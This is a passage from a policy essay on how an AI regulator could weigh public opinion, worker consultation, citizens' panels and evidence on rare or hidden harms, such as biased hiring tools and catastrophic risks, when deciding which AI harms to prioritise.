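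The companies' recent decisions to slow down happen to match public opinion. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, less than two months after AP-NORC found that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. However, the companies explain their caution by pointing to technical dangers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, discusses cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as risks that depend on developers' choices. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident and early evidence of an upcoming model's hacking ability.

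A narrow focus is defensible because a developer can test whether its model helps someone make a biological weapon, but not how many clerks a bank will dismiss. This focus works only if somebody else handles the remaining harms. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and that these have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. If legislators copy the companies' list of harms along with their methods, job loss and discrimination will depend mainly on employment and equality laws written before employers could buy a system to sort every job application.

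### Consulting workers and citizens

Consultation can supply the reasons behind an opinion, which polls usually lack. A trade union can explain which step of a task the software gets wrong, and an official can then check the claim. Workers might also raise objections that managers would not expect. In Nikolova's Dutch experiment, adding a human supervisor to an AI safety monitor barely reduced people's objections, although she had predicted it would. An employer who had consulted workers first might have addressed the monitoring itself instead of adding a supervisor.

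Direct evidence on consulting workers about AI is thin, so the best evidence comes from older forms of worker representation. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 German reform under which newly founded stock corporations no longer had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Comparing companies founded just before and just after the change, they found that worker representation had no effect on wages and did not reduce investment. This weakens the fear that giving workers a say will block new technology, but it also suggests that a minority of seats may not win workers much of the gains from it.

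Citizens' panels are groups of randomly chosen people who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended relaxing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and in a referendum the next year 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly gave politicians a good indication of what voters would accept, though the result does not show that it changed voters' minds.

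AI companies have also experimented with public input. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This is evidence that public input can change how a model behaves without making it less capable. However, the participants were asked about rules for a chatbot's answers, not about which harms the company should work on first.

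A panel is too small to measure public opinion reliably. In the invented country, even a perfectly random panel of 100 workers would put job loss ahead of fraud about one time in three by chance. Panels are more useful for the arguments and compromises that members reach after hearing from people who disagree. Open consultations may attract thousands of replies from the people and organisations most motivated to write, while workers who see replacement as inevitable may not reply at all. A regulator could do better by inviting a random sample of workers from exposed and unexposed occupations and paying them for their time.

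### Harms that people rarely name

A regulator who followed opinion alone would neglect harms that are hard to see. In the German survey, only 5% of respondents made diversity, non-discrimination and fairness their top priority for governing AI. One reason may be that people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible, as Bigman and colleagues found in their experiments.

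People harmed by an AI system may not know it. Suppose a hiring tool screens 500,000 applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 10,000 people, because of their sex or race. Most will receive an ordinary rejection email and never complain. An opinion poll would miss this problem, but audits that compare how the tool treats similar applicants can find it.

Harms to minorities also rank low in national rankings. If a harm affects 20% of the population and all of them rank it first, it could still rank below a harm that 30% of people put first. The majority's priorities don't justify leaving a minority unprotected, which is why many countries prohibit discrimination by law.

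Rare catastrophes raise a similar problem. The specialists in the Delphi study expected some of the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks. People worried about next month's rent have little reason to mention biological weapons to a pollster. Neglecting these risks does no harm in most years, so public opinion is unlikely to correct the mistake until after a disaster.

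One safeguard is to reserve part of the budget for harms chosen based on evidence of their severity and probability, whatever the polls show. If the regulator set aside 30 of its 100 inspectors, it could use opinion to help assign the other 70. The right number to reserve depends on how much harm an extra inspector could prevent, and reserving too many would take staff away from problems that people face every day.

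The regulator can also tell people about a neglected harm and then poll them again. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that drawing attention to one danger need not distract people from others. For example, an agency could publish its audit findings on biased hiring tools and repeat its poll a few months later. If people who understood the findings still showed little concern, the second poll would be better evidence of their priorities than the first. The agency would still have to protect the applicants whom the tools had wrongly rejected.
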